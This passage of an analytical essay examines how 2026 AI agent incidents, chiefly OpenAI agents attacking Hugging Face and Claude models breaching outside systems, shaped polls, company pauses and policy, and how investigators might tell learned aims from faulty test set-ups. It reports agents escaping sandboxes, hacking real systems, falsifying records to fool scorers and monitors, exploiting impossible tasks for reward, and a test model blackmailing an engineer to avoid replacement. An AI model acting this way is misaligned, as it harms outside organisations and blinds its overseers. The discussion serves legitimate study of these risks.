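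By 2011 the world's power reactors, many of them similar in design, had run for more than 14,000 reactor-years. That was too little operating experience to measure the rate of severe accidents precisely, but enough to rule out some wild estimates. AI companies replace their models with more capable ones every few months, so a good record for one model is weaker evidence about the next than it would be for reactors of similar design. If the loss-of-control view is right, the record may be least informative when the danger is greatest, because the danger is supposed to come from abilities that earlier models lacked.

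Both sides in the nuclear dispute also agreed on how harm occurs. Fuel that loses its cooling overheats and melts, radioactive material can escape, and people who receive a large enough dose become ill. Scientists still argue about the effects of small doses, but they can measure the dose. The two sides in the AI dispute don't agree on how a misaligned system would escape human control, or whether it would, and no instrument can measure how close one has come. That is why Kapoor and Narayanan could look at the same attack as Cotra and not see it as progress toward a loss of control.

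Unlike a reactor, an AI system may behave better when it is being inspected. The agents that attacked Hugging Face spent days working out what would satisfy a scorer, and some altered the record of what they had done. Inspectors of AI systems therefore have to check that the evidence is genuine as well as interpret it. The worst outcome that Soares fears would also leave nobody to study it or argue about it, whereas people have done both for decades after the worst nuclear accidents.

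An AI incident could change the general public's views more than Fukushima changed those of the Swiss, even if it hardly changes experts' views, because people without a settled view have less to defend. Researchers who studied Britain after Chernobyl thought the accident changed few minds partly because people had already formed opinions about nuclear power and interpreted the news to fit them. Most people in Engagious' focus groups, by contrast, had never heard of the Hugging Face attack, and many had probably not thought much about AI agents.

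## Did the AI incidents of 2026 change public opinion and policy?

In the autumn of 2026, most Americans wanted AI companies to slow down or stop, and the heads of several of those companies said they wanted a slowdown too. OpenAI had twice paused some of its training. President Trump, who had called fears of AI destroying humanity a hoax, was setting up a task force on superintelligence. All this happened within three months of OpenAI's admission about Hugging Face. That vivid failure appears to have changed many minds, but it is harder to show that it caused these changes or that the people involved now agree about the risk.

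### Why a disaster can change policy without changing minds

In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon described policymaking as three streams that mostly run separately. In one, officials notice problems. In another, specialists draft proposals and argue over them, often for years before anyone in power takes an interest. The third is politics, including elections and the public mood. Major change becomes likely when the three meet, which Kingdon called a policy window. Windows close quickly, so they favour people who already have a proposal written. A focusing event, as political scientists call something like a plane crash or a flood, can open a window by drawing officials' attention to a problem. Kingdon doubted that such events achieve much alone, and thought they usually have to confirm an existing worry or come in a series.

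Thomas Birkland developed the idea of a focusing event in *After Disaster* (1997). He defined it as a sudden, fairly rare event that is either harmful or a sign of greater harm to come. The harm falls on a particular place or group, and the public learns of the event at about the same time as policymakers. One of his cases was the oil tanker Exxon Valdez, which ran aground in Alaska in 1989. Congress had argued for more than a decade about who should pay for oil spills, and it passed a law the following year. Birkland also found that earthquakes led to more discussion of prevention than hurricanes did, because scientists and engineers had organised to press for earthquake safety and no comparable group existed for hurricanes.

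Policy changes after an AI incident are weak evidence that anyone has revised their view of AI, because an incident can help people pass rules they already wanted. For example, a senator who had wanted strict rules on oil spills since the 1970s learned little from the Exxon Valdez spill, but could win the vote after it.

In a survey of 3,008 registered US voters that ended on June 3, 27% thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues (Jain 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). An incident could make people who already think extinction is likely care more about AI policy without making them more pessimistic. Repeating both questions after an incident would show whether voters' priorities, their beliefs or both had changed.

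The Hugging Face attack only partly fits Birkland's definition. It did little direct harm, so it counts mainly as a sign of greater harm to come, and the rival camps disagree about whether to expect that harm. The news also came out in pieces between mid-July and the end of August.

### American opinion before OpenAI's announcement

OpenAI announced its part in the attack on July 21. The best baseline for public opinion is the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 1,320 American adults that ended on July 19, though a few participants might already have read Hugging Face's disclosure. The centre had asked 1,241 of them the same questions in February and March, so it could see whether individuals had changed their answers.

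The incidents mostly hadn't changed public opinion. The share of people expecting AI to have a negative effect on the country over the next ten years went from 42% to 40%, and the share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI went from 65% to 68%. Both changes were small enough to be due to chance. But opposition to new data centres in people's own areas rose from 49% to 61%, with increases from 57% to 69% among Democrats and from 39% to 54% among Republicans. This resembles the parallel updating found in the death penalty experiments, and it happened before people could have heard about OpenAI's runaway agents. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), based on interviews in March, found that opponents of local data centres most often cited electricity costs and water use.

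Other measures had been getting worse for a year or more. The Quinnipiac University Poll found that 55% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up from 44% in April 2025. The share expecting it to reduce the number of jobs rose from 56% to 70% over the same period. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that the share who think AI does more harm than good rose from 31% in 2025 to 39% in 2026. Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* covered these results in late July, so most of the interviews probably took place before OpenAI's announcement.

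Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the US are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that in June, 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021. The whole increase came between 2022 and 2023, around the time ChatGPT became popular, and the figure had hardly moved since.

### American opinion afterwards

The most useful comparison is the Quinnipiac University Poll's question about daily life, because the pollsters asked it again in September. In the report released on September 30, which has the same title as the March one, 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, two points lower than in March. If the September poll had about the same margin of error as the March one, the margin for the change is nearly five points, so a real increase of more than about three points is unlikely, much less than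 the previous year's 11-point increase. Someone could still become more afraid of losing control of AI without expecting it to do them more harm day to day.

YouGov (2026) asked Americans between May 29 and June 1 how fast AI was advancing, and asked what appears to be the same question on July 25–27. The share saying "too quickly" fell from 71% to 68% among Democrats, rose from 59% to 65% among independents, and fell from 66% to 56% among Republicans. Each party is roughly a third of the sample, so the margin of error for a change within a party is about eight points. The Republican drop is slightly more than that, but it is unlikely to be a reaction to the attack, because the July interviews began only four days after OpenAI's announcement and most people in Engagious' focus groups still hadn't heard of the attack in August.

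The table lists the main polls by interview date. Figures are directly comparable only if they come from the same pollster and the same question.

| Interviews in 2026 | Pollster | View | Share who held it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Before July 21** | | | |
| February 17–23 | Pew Research Center | AI is advancing too quickly | 63% |
| March 19–23 | Quinnipiac University Poll | AI will do more harm than good in daily life | 55% |
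| May 29–June 1 | YouGov | AI is advancing too quickly | Democrats 71%, Republicans 66% |
| June 16–July 19 | Annenberg Public Policy Center | Government has done too little to regulate AI | 68% (Democrats 80%, Republicans 58%) |
| June 22–28 | Pew Research Center | More concerned than excited about AI | 52% |
| **After July 21** | | | |
| July 25–27 | YouGov | AI is advancing too quickly | 63% (Democrats 68%, Republicans 56%) |
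| September 24–28 | Labow, for AP-NORC | AI is developing too fast | 64% (Democrats 76%, Republicans 54%) |
| Released September 30 | Quinnipiac University Poll | AI will do more harm than good in daily life | 53% |

Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) put the share who held that view at 63% in February, and *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reported 64% in October. The two figures are not directly comparable, because 16% of Pew's participants said they weren't sure, while almost everyone in the October AP-NORC poll picked an answer. Among Pew's participants who had a view, 75% said "too quickly", so the change from February to October could be read as a fall.

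Comparing answers to different poll questions can also make concern about AI appear to rise sharply. In Jain's survey, 27% of voters thought extinction was likely, and in September Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) reported a figure more than twice as high. The two figures aren't comparable, because a person can fear that something could happen without thinking it likely.

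### Did Democrats and Republicans move apart?

The clearest change is a wider gap between liberals and conservatives. In YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, concern that AI could end humanity rose among liberals from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026, while among conservatives it was 45% and then 44%. This is not belief polarization, because only one side moved.

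The July attack can't explain all of this, and may explain little of it. An earlier YouGov report had found more Americans worried about the end of the human race in 2025 than a few months before. Political leaders had also taken sides by September. On September 14, Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a hoax (Associated Press, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*, September 2026). A week later, YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans thought the risks of AI were very serious. Some people may have been responding to what their own side was saying, as with conservatives after Fukushima.

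People in the industry also gave many warnings in September. Coxon resigned from Anthropic, and several AI company leaders called for a slowdown. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) linked that month's alarming poll to such warnings, and YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* made the same link in Britain. The incidents may have affected opinion indirectly by encouraging insiders to speak and journalists to listen to them. But a poll taken after both an attack and a week of warnings can't separate their effects.

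The public's main worry also differed from the AI safety community's. In a Quinnipiac University poll, 52% of Americans said they were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, while 33% were more concerned about autonomous agents doing so. The second figure would presumably have been higher if the July attack had dominated people's thinking.

### What the companies did

The incidents had their most obvious effect on OpenAI. On August 18 it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (August 2026). In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI described a second pause, from September 20 to October 1, in the training and testing of its most capable models. It began after a research model gained limited internet access, the same kind of lapse that had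 preceded the July attack. OpenAI now trains its leading models without a live internet connection. It also requires a written, evidence-based argument that a model is safe, and a review before staff or the public can use it.

Each camp can read these measures as support for its own view. A security engineer could say that cutting off the internet was the obvious precaution all along. Someone who fears loss of control could reply that OpenAI resumed training more capable models after less than two weeks, though no one had shown how to give them better aims. Cotra told Axios that the industry also needed agreed rules, enforced "uniformly and fairly".

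The letter *Pacing the Frontier* came out on July 28, a week after OpenAI's announcement. Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* reports that nearly 1,400 employees of technology companies called on the US government to start planning for a coordinated slowdown. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Organising that many people in a week is hard, so some of them had probably been discussing the idea before the attack opened what Kingdon calls a policy window.

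Some people at rival companies treated the attack as evidence about their own models. Ethan Perez, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, wrote that no lab had a robust solution and that companies should act as if the incident had happened to them. Platformer also reported that the UK's AI Security Institute had recently found that every model in one of its hacking evaluations tried to cheat at least some of the time. If other companies' models cheat too, it is harder to blame the attack on OpenAI's carelessness alone.

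Amodei called for a slowdown in September, with support from Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he set out the laws he wanted. Companies would have to assess their models' risks, submit to outside testing and let evaluators work inside their labs. The government could block dangerous training, and a company that had built a much stronger model would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help develop the next one. Amodei and Soares both now say that development is going too fast, but Amodei still opposes a general pause, while Soares wants countries to stop making AI smarter.

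### What governments did

In Congress, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. The bill, which has not become law, would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain warning traits, and pause advanced AI development. *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (November 2026), in the libertarian magazine Reason, reported that Casar was by then prioritizing a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI. Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Democrat, took a more moderate position, telling Common Dreams that the country needed to "pump the brakes" until it had rules, including compulsory testing and safeguards.

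In June an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but the government didn't hear about it until September. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026) reports that the prime minister considered the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". These judgements are compatible, because a government can object to a foreign company's software entering its systems, and to learning about it three months late, whatever it thinks about superintelligence. The breach is a good argument for compulsory incident reporting, and the argument would be nearly the same if a human employee had been responsible.

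Trump's statements changed several times. He had resisted a slowdown because he thought it would help China, according to *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026). Three weeks after the "hoax" remark, he announced the task force, which he called the Super Intelligence Force. In early November he told reporters that he didn't mind guardrails as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters. But on November 19 he told foreign leaders that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported.

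The Hugging Face attack doesn't explain this sequence well, because Trump already knew about eight weeks of news coverage when he called the danger a hoax. By October, the politics had changed more than the evidence. Midterm elections were approaching, and 67% of Americans in the AP-NORC poll disapproved of how he was handling AI. He may also have heard something persuasive in private. In public, he accepted some safeguards but kept his main argument about China, so there is little sign that his basic view changed.

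### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on technology, dismissed Amodei's November plan as "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it and uses them for its own benefit. A large company can afford evaluators and lawyers, but the expense may put a small competitor out of business. Investors had made the same complaint about the slowdown in August, and some feared for open-source AI. In *AI Experts Say That the ‘Rogue AI’ Scare Was Overblown*, Bolt (2026) wrote on the conservative site Townhall that big AI companies stood to gain from regulation.

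When the head of an AI company asks for the government to have the power to block his own training runs, people worried about loss of control see a striking admission, while Sacks sees a company trying to keep its lead. Sacks held this view before the incidents. In October 2025 he accused Anthropic of running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". His charge is consistent, but it also means that more warnings from Anthropic probably won't persuade him of anything.

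The details of a law would be better evidence. A compulsory wait would hurt the company with the strongest model most, so it would be odd for a market leader to want one. Testing requirements could protect the leaders if they applied to every developer, but most small and open-source developers would be exempt if the requirements applied only to companies spending billions of dollars on a model. Sacks and Amodei could therefore debate where to set the spending threshold without first agreeing on whether Amodei is sincere.

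### Agreement about measures

Ordinary Americans agree much more about safety measures than about how dangerous AI is. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, with similar shares in both parties. The Quinnipiac University Poll found that 86% would make AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. In the same poll, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and another 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found more support for slowing AI than for stopping it.

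In July focus groups that Engagious ran before adding the Hugging Face story to its script, liberals and conservatives supported six policies whether or not they worried about a catastrophe. The policies included government testing, mandatory incident reporting and an emergency "kill switch". Conservatives disliked "more regulation" in general but were more open to specific rules. Some liberals accepted the rules but doubted that the government would enforce them competently. People who worry about jobs, children or electricity bills can want AI companies to be supervised without believing that the companies' agents might take over.

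This agreement is easier to reach in a poll than in a law. Nearly everyone can support keeping AI under human control, and Trump could say he favours it too, but Sanders would ban superintelligence to achieve it, while Amodei would let companies keep building under supervision.

Concern was widespread in both parties by the autumn, but the evidence doesn't show that the incidents caused much of it. The gap between left and right seems to have widened over the past three years. The specialists who became more worried still disagree about where AI is heading. The incidents probably had more effect on what companies and politicians were willing to do. But even before OpenAI had admitted anything, 58% of Republicans and 80% of Democrats in Annenberg's survey thought the government was doing too little.

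## Which facts about an incident would separate the rival explanations?

OpenAI's pauses and new safeguards would have made sense whatever had caused its agents to misbehave, but what people should expect from the next model depends much more on the cause. The learned-aims explanation is that the agents acted on aims they had learned in training. If so, similar conduct should turn up in other tasks and under better instructions. The set-up explanation is that OpenAI set up the test badly, with unclear instructions or missing safeguards, in which case the conduct should disappear once engineers correct the fault.

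An agent with bad aims and an agent with bad instructions can both escape through the same security flaw, so finding the flaw reveals a lot about the company but very little about the agent. The answers to eight other questions are more useful for distinguishing the two explanations.

| Question | Answer that favours learned aims | Answer that favours a faulty set-up |
|---|---|---|
| What did the instructions allow? | They clearly ruled the conduct out | They permitted it or left it open |
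| Which safety training did the model have? | The same as released models | Little, or a deliberately weakened version |
| Did the model recognise the rule it broke? | Yes, in its written reasoning | No, it misread the rule or the situation |
| Did it hide its conduct? | Yes, from the people in charge | No, it acted openly |
| Does the conduct recur after a correction? | Yes, including in new tasks | No |
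| Does it appear at other companies? | Yes, in tests with different faults | Only in tests with the same fault |
| How often does it occur per task? | Often, even in ordinary tasks | Only in broken or impossible tasks |
| Does it grow with capability? | Yes, under the same conditions | No |

### What the agents knew

Like Woodward, Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, thought in July that the model had done what it was asked. That is hard to believe, because the instructions banned using any other flaw. But agents that found the message board also received requests and assignments from other agents. Greenblatt and his METR co-investigators think some agents may have taken these as instructions, since OpenAI had trained them to collaborate in certain cases.

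It is harder to establish which safety training the agents had. If OpenAI had used its normal alignment methods on them, the attack was a failure of those methods, and OpenAI needs better ones. If it had weakened or left out some of the methods to measure hacking ability, the attack shows that running such models is dangerous, but not that the normal methods would have failed. OpenAI would then need to stop running such models inside weak containment.

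The August investigation ruled out the possibility that the research model behind most of the attack was "helpful-only" (trained to comply with almost any request) or built to demonstrate dangerous behaviour. But OpenAI redacted some details of how it had trained the model, so outsiders still can't tell which alignment methods it used. Until they can, the attack is much stronger evidence that OpenAI failed to contain and monitor its agents than that its alignment methods don't work.

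GPT-5.6 Sol is more informative than the research model because the public already uses it. OpenAI had switched off the separate filters that block hacking requests, but Sol still had the training of a released model, and some Sol agents joined the attack. They made up a small share of the attackers, which could mean that Sol was much less likely to attack than the research model, or only that OpenAI ran fewer copies of it. Separating these explanations would require knowing how many Sol agents faced the same tasks and what share of them joined.

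It is fairly clear that the agents recognised the rule. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another acknowledged that the attack was out of scope, but reasoned that it should continue because its task was impossible and its peers were already attacking. The investigators checked only 10 to 30 transcripts for this, but found no agent that had concluded the hacking was an intended part of the task.

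The agents still observed some limits. One found email credentials on a machine the group had taken over and considered writing to a researcher for access to a private dataset. It asked for consent on the message board, where another agent vetoed the idea as social engineering (manipulating people to get access), and the first agent dropped it. The agents were breaking into a company at the time, so their training had evidently left them with some scruples and not others. Unclear instructions alone would not easily explain that.

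The evidence on whether the agents tried to hide their actions is mixed. They tampered with records to fool an automated scorer, but rarely seemed to have people in mind. There were a few exceptions, such as an agent that labelled a malicious change to Hugging Face's code "isolated diagnostics". Across about 1,300 transcripts, the investigators found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that did. Some thought it wasn't their job, and others saw no easy way to do it.

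The two August reports also seem to disagree about how far the tampering got. OpenAI's technical report concludes that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use. Greenblatt and the METR investigators found false outputs in at least 96 of the transcripts OpenAI gave them. Both could be right if the monitors use different records from those transcripts, and anyone who relies on the monitors would want to know whether they do.

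### Impossible tasks and rewarded shortcuts

OpenAI found that 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks had never been solved by any model. These made up 22% of all tasks but 93% of those that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one that some model had solved. Agents also took part more often when OpenAI let them work for longer.

The 93% figure does little to separate the two explanations, because both predict a large difference between solvable and impossible tasks. It seems to favor the set-up explanation, since OpenAI could have removed the impossible tasks, but an agent that had learned to succeed by any available means would also cheat mainly when it couldn't succeed honestly. The figure does show where to look for the conduct, since a test made up of solvable tasks would probably have missed most of it.

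Events in training are better evidence. OpenAI asked one agent to post on a practice social media site and make the post show a particular time, although the site had no way to set one. The agent found that its browser had unusually broad permissions, used them to take control of the machine, and changed the time. Another agent, which had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original, broke into the place where the original was stored and copied it. Both agents received a reward, which made their successors more likely to do similar things. OpenAI found that this kind of probing increased during one of the training runs that produced the research model. Unauthorised communication between agents stayed about as common, but serious cases, such as sharing prohibited data, rose sharply.

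So there is direct evidence for half of the learned-aims explanation, that the agents learned the habit in training. OpenAI's evidence counts against the other half, that the habit would persist after a correction. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model attacks computer systems during ExploitGym tasks. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold with the instructions and software that OpenAI uses in its public products.

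OpenAI calls these experiments preliminary, and "could fall" may describe the best result rather than the typical one. If a hundredfold reduction had applied evenly to the 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face, seven would still have done so, and a single agent was enough to start the message board. But agents that behave so differently under different instructions don't fit the simple explanation that they pursue a fixed aim regardless of what they're told.

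### Changing one thing at a time

*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude models had broken into the systems of three outside organisations during capture-the-flag hacking exercises. The instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, and set no limits on where it could search for the flag. But the internet was still connected because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the company that built the exercises. Anthropic judged this to be closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because Claude seemed to think the real companies were part of the exercise.

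That was a reasonable first guess, and the set-up explanation had much more in its favour here than at OpenAI. Anthropic later withdrew it, after its researchers had reloaded the transcripts at various points, edited what the model could see, and let it continue from there many times. They concluded that they should not have inferred Claude's beliefs from what it said it believed.

In the most worrying case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which programmers install most Python software, and 15 real systems ran it. The model kept writing that the internet around it was simulated. When the researchers showed other copies of Mythos 5 the same evidence piece by piece, those copies judged 79% of it to be signs of a real system, whereas the model had clearly done so about 1% of the time during the incident.

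The researchers then added signs that the internet was real, just before the model committed to the upload. The share of replays in which it acknowledged that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. But it acted outside the exercise about 45% of the time with or without the added signs. If a mistaken belief had caused this conduct, correcting the belief should have made the conduct less frequent. Only a blunt statement that it had reached a live machine on the public internet stopped the model from uploading the package by the original route.

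Claude Opus 4.7 responded differently. It had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was allowed to attack. When the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead much less often, so a misunderstanding about permission explains much of what it did. Although the Mythos 5 incident looked similar in July, a misunderstanding about what was real explains little of that model's behaviour.

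A correction can also work and then wear off. When the researchers reminded Mythos 5 which systems it was allowed to touch, it stopped at once in 90% of replays. When the reminder came three steps earlier, it stopped in only 40%. Whether the conduct recurs after a correction may therefore depend on how long the model keeps running, so anyone who reports that a fix worked should say how long the model ran afterwards.

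The replays in these experiments begin in the middle of a transcript, so the model may only be continuing what it had already been doing. To address this weakness, Anthropic also built a complete imitation of the Mythos 5 exercise. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of attempts, while two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in about 30%. So among Anthropic's models, this conduct has not simply increased with capability. Anthropic thinks more alignment training may explain part of the improvement. However, the newer models did harm only after writing that their surroundings were simulated, as they were in this test.

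Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes another test, run by the UK's AI Security Institute, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet. The institute had given the model internet access on purpose, so an accidental connection can't explain what it did. Missing safeguards still could, because both tests ran with the usual safeguards against hacking switched off.

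### An invented score

Bayes' rule can combine several findings of this kind. In an example with invented numbers, someone gives the learned-aims explanation a 20% chance and the set-up explanation an 80% chance, so the odds are 1 to 4. Investigators then make three findings about the incident.

| Finding | Chance if aims were learned | Chance if the set-up was at fault | Likelihood ratio | Odds afterwards | Probability of learned aims |
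|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The test was poorly isolated | 70% | 70% | 1 | 1 to 4 | 20% |
| The instructions clearly prohibited the conduct | 60% | 20% | 3 | 3 to 4 | 43% |
| The conduct recurred after a repair | 50% | 10% | 5 | 15 to 4 | 79% |

The poor isolation doesn't change the odds that learned aims are to blame, though it may produce most of the headlines. The other two findings are enough for a doubter to conclude that learned aims are probably to blame.

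Multiplying the ratios is correct only if each one takes the earlier findings into account. Suppose the investigators also discover that the agent mentioned the prohibition in its reasoning. Taken alone, this might have a ratio of 3, which would bring the odds to 45 to 4, or 92%. But the reader already knows that the prohibition was clear, and an agent that reads a clear prohibition will probably mention it whatever its aims are. Given the earlier findings, the ratio might be only 1.1, which would raise the probability from 79% to just over 80%. Readers can easily make the same mistake with news coverage by counting five articles based on one OpenAI report as five findings.

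For July 2026, a reader could reasonably accept the first two rows of the table but not the third. OpenAI repaired its systems in early July, and agents had a new message board within about a day of the restart. But OpenAI had repaired the software the agents exploited without changing their aims or instructions, so they would probably look for another way out under either explanation. OpenAI's later experiment is the closest thing to a test of better instructions. If a reader thinks its hundredfold drop is half as likely under the learned-aims explanation as under the other, the odds after the prohibition fall from 3:4 to 1.5:4, which gives the learned-aims explanation a probability of 27%. The rewards OpenAI found in training would raise the odds again.

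The two explanations can both be true. The most likely account of what happened in July is that training taught the agents to get around obstacles, and that impossible tasks and weak instructions about outside systems gave them occasions to do so. The score is therefore most useful for showing which missing fact would change the answer most. For July, that fact is what the same models do in new tasks after OpenAI has changed their training.

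### Stories and comparisons

In the 1970s, several research teams tried to teach sign language to apes. A chimpanzee called Washoe saw a swan and signed "water" and "bird", and admirers thought she had invented a name for it. But she might equally have been naming the water and then the bird. The psychologist Herbert Terrace studied recordings of his chimpanzee, Nim, and found that much of Nim's signing copied what his teachers had just signed.

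Summerfield and colleagues (2025) argue in *Lessons from a Chimp* that research on AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of unintended goals, was repeating these mistakes. They say researchers relied too much on striking anecdotes, often ran no control condition, and described results in words like "wants" and "pretends" without a clear theory of what those words meant. Without claiming that AI is safe, they wanted experiments that could distinguish scheming from simpler explanations, such as a model following a hint in its instructions.

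In the third of Anthropic's July incidents, an internal research model broke into a company's systems, realised the company was real, and stopped without prompting. Anthropic cited this as a reason for cautious optimism but warned that three incidents weren't a controlled comparison. When its researchers later replayed the transcript from the point where the model realised the company was real, it backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of attempts, so the original stop was probably luck.

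An alarming story can mislead in the same way, and another replay made this model look better. The researchers changed its instructions so that it could end the task without penalty if its environment had broken. It then gave up every time within four steps of losing its intended target. A human employee who can't finish a job can usually tell somebody, but many test environments give an agent no way to do that.

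The model's lack of other options was also central to the argument over Anthropic's best-known test, from 2025. Claude Opus 4 played an assistant at a fictional company and read emails revealing that the engineer about to replace it was having an affair. According to SOFX, a defence news site, it threatened to expose the affair in 84% of runs, even when the emails described its replacement as more capable and similar in values. Many people took this as evidence of an AI that would do anything to survive. Critics replied that the researchers had contrived a scenario that could only end in blackmail. Anthropic had explained that the scenario left the model a choice between blackmail and accepting replacement, and that the model preferred milder methods, such as pleading by email, when it had them.

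The 84% is a rate for one contrived situation, so it can't be used to estimate how often Claude would blackmail people at work. But an artificial situation is useful because researchers can alter it. *Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch et al., 2025) tested 16 models from several companies in similar scenarios and found that models from every developer sometimes resorted to blackmail or other harmful acts. Explicit instructions not to do such things made them less frequent but did not come close to eliminating them. These results are evidence against blaming the instructions alone or a single company.

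In one comparison, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the engineer in 55% of the runs where it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it wrote that it was in a test. This is weaker evidence than it looks that models behave worse when they think nobody is testing them, because the researchers didn't assign those beliefs at random. Something else about a run could have affected both what the model wrote about the situation and what it did.

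Researchers can separate rival explanations by assigning a single difference at random. Suppose a company's staff suspect that a model works less hard when it helps with safety research. Their anecdotes can't settle it, because safety research may just be harder. The company could write 400 coding tasks and tell the model that a random half are safety research and the other half are research to make AI more capable. If the model completed 30% of the first half and 45% of the second, a difference in difficulty would be unlikely to explain the gap.

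Because the descriptions were assigned to tasks at random, differences in difficulty couldn't easily explain a gap that large. Poor security couldn't easily explain it either, because the model wouldn't have to break out of anything. The gap would suggest that something the model had learned was the cause, but it wouldn't show what. A person who expects AI to resist human control and a person who thinks the model had absorbed a clumsy version of ordinary ethics could both accept the result.

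### How many incidents, out of how many tasks?

Before the Hugging Face attack, METR had collected 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that they came from a study, published in May 2026, of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Some agents had escaped from sandboxes, and others had invented results or hidden what they had done. METR (2026) rated each incident on two scales, one for how far the agent knowingly went beyond what the user intended and the other for how much it did to avoid detection. The word "rogue" covers both, but an agent can go far beyond the user's intentions openly, or tell an elaborate lie about a trivial task.

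METR also concluded that models at all four companies had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", according to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*. That makes it hard to treat the July attack as peculiar to OpenAI. In one of METR's other examples, Claude Opus 4.6 used up its paid computing credits during a test, found free computing online and passed, although it had recognised that its instructions didn't allow this. But companies train their models in similar ways and borrow each other's tests, so the results from the four companies aren't independent evidence. The same outside firm built all the exercises behind Anthropic's own break-ins.

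The 44 incidents also don't show how often agents fail unless we know how many tasks they carried out. More than 4% of tasks went badly wrong if the total was a thousand, but only about one in 23 million did if it was a billion. A count can rise because agents have become worse, because companies run more of them, or because somebody has started looking for incidents.

Public databases have the same problem, and their totals also depend on what counts as one incident. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1604* covers the whole Hugging Face attack, which involved 700 agents and several days of hacking, while a related entry covers 53 instances of OpenAI agents posting users' images on outside websites. Each entry adds one to the total. The database also groups similar cases under the first report, which is sensible for a catalogue of things that can go wrong but means that the number of entries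 doesn't show how often misconduct happens. The monitor behind OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026) gathers its cases automatically from the news, so its totals probably reflect journalists' interest in AI as well as AI's behaviour.

Even a published denominator can mislead, because the failure rate depends on which runs are counted. Anthropic first found six bad runs among 141,006 in which Claude could have reached the internet, or about one in 23,500. It later found a seventh, and widened its search to roughly 481 million transcripts without finding anything else as serious. Seven in 481 million is about one in 69 million, a rate almost three thousand times lower, although Claude's conduct was the same. Most of the added transcripts came from situations where a break-in was unlikely or impossible. It would be more useful to know how often Claude attacks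 a real system when it can reach one and its intended task has failed. In a similar situation, the imitation exercise produced rates of 30% to 80%.

A low overall rate still matters to someone deciding whether to use the product. The rate under pressure matters more to the dispute about AI risk, because people will give more capable agents harder tasks and more access. The July attack also shows that agents may not fail independently. Once one agent found a way in, hundreds joined within hours, so multiplying a small rate per task by the number of tasks could badly underestimate the chance of a large incident.

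METR proposes that companies log such incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones in depth, with independent researchers leading or at least reviewing the work. Investigators would ask whether the agent would have done something more harmful in other circumstances, which training had reinforced its conduct, and whether the company's planned fix would address the cause. They would need to run the models themselves, interview staff and search the training data for earlier examples. In the most thorough investigations, they would retrain a model without some of that data to see whether the conduct disappeared. This would test the learned-aims explanation more directly than reading transcripts.

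A full investigation could take months, and companies have commercial reasons to keep their training methods private. In the Hugging Face case, the outside team spent six days at OpenAI and could not run the research model that carried out most of the attack. METR has since agreed to an eight-week investigation of Anthropic's four incidents, which can be extended. Anthropic has promised to give METR transcripts from outside the incident period, and will let employees share confidential information with it.

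## Can opponents say in advance what would change their minds?

Even a thorough investigation may not reduce disagreement if opponents decide what each finding means only after reading it. This is harder to do if they say beforehand which findings would count against their views. The philosopher Karl Popper argued that a scientific theory has to rule something out, because a theory that fits every possible observation gives no reason to expect one over another. The loss-of-control and normal-technology views differ greatly about the distant future, but it is harder to find anything that either rules out in the next few years.

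### Will there be a warning?

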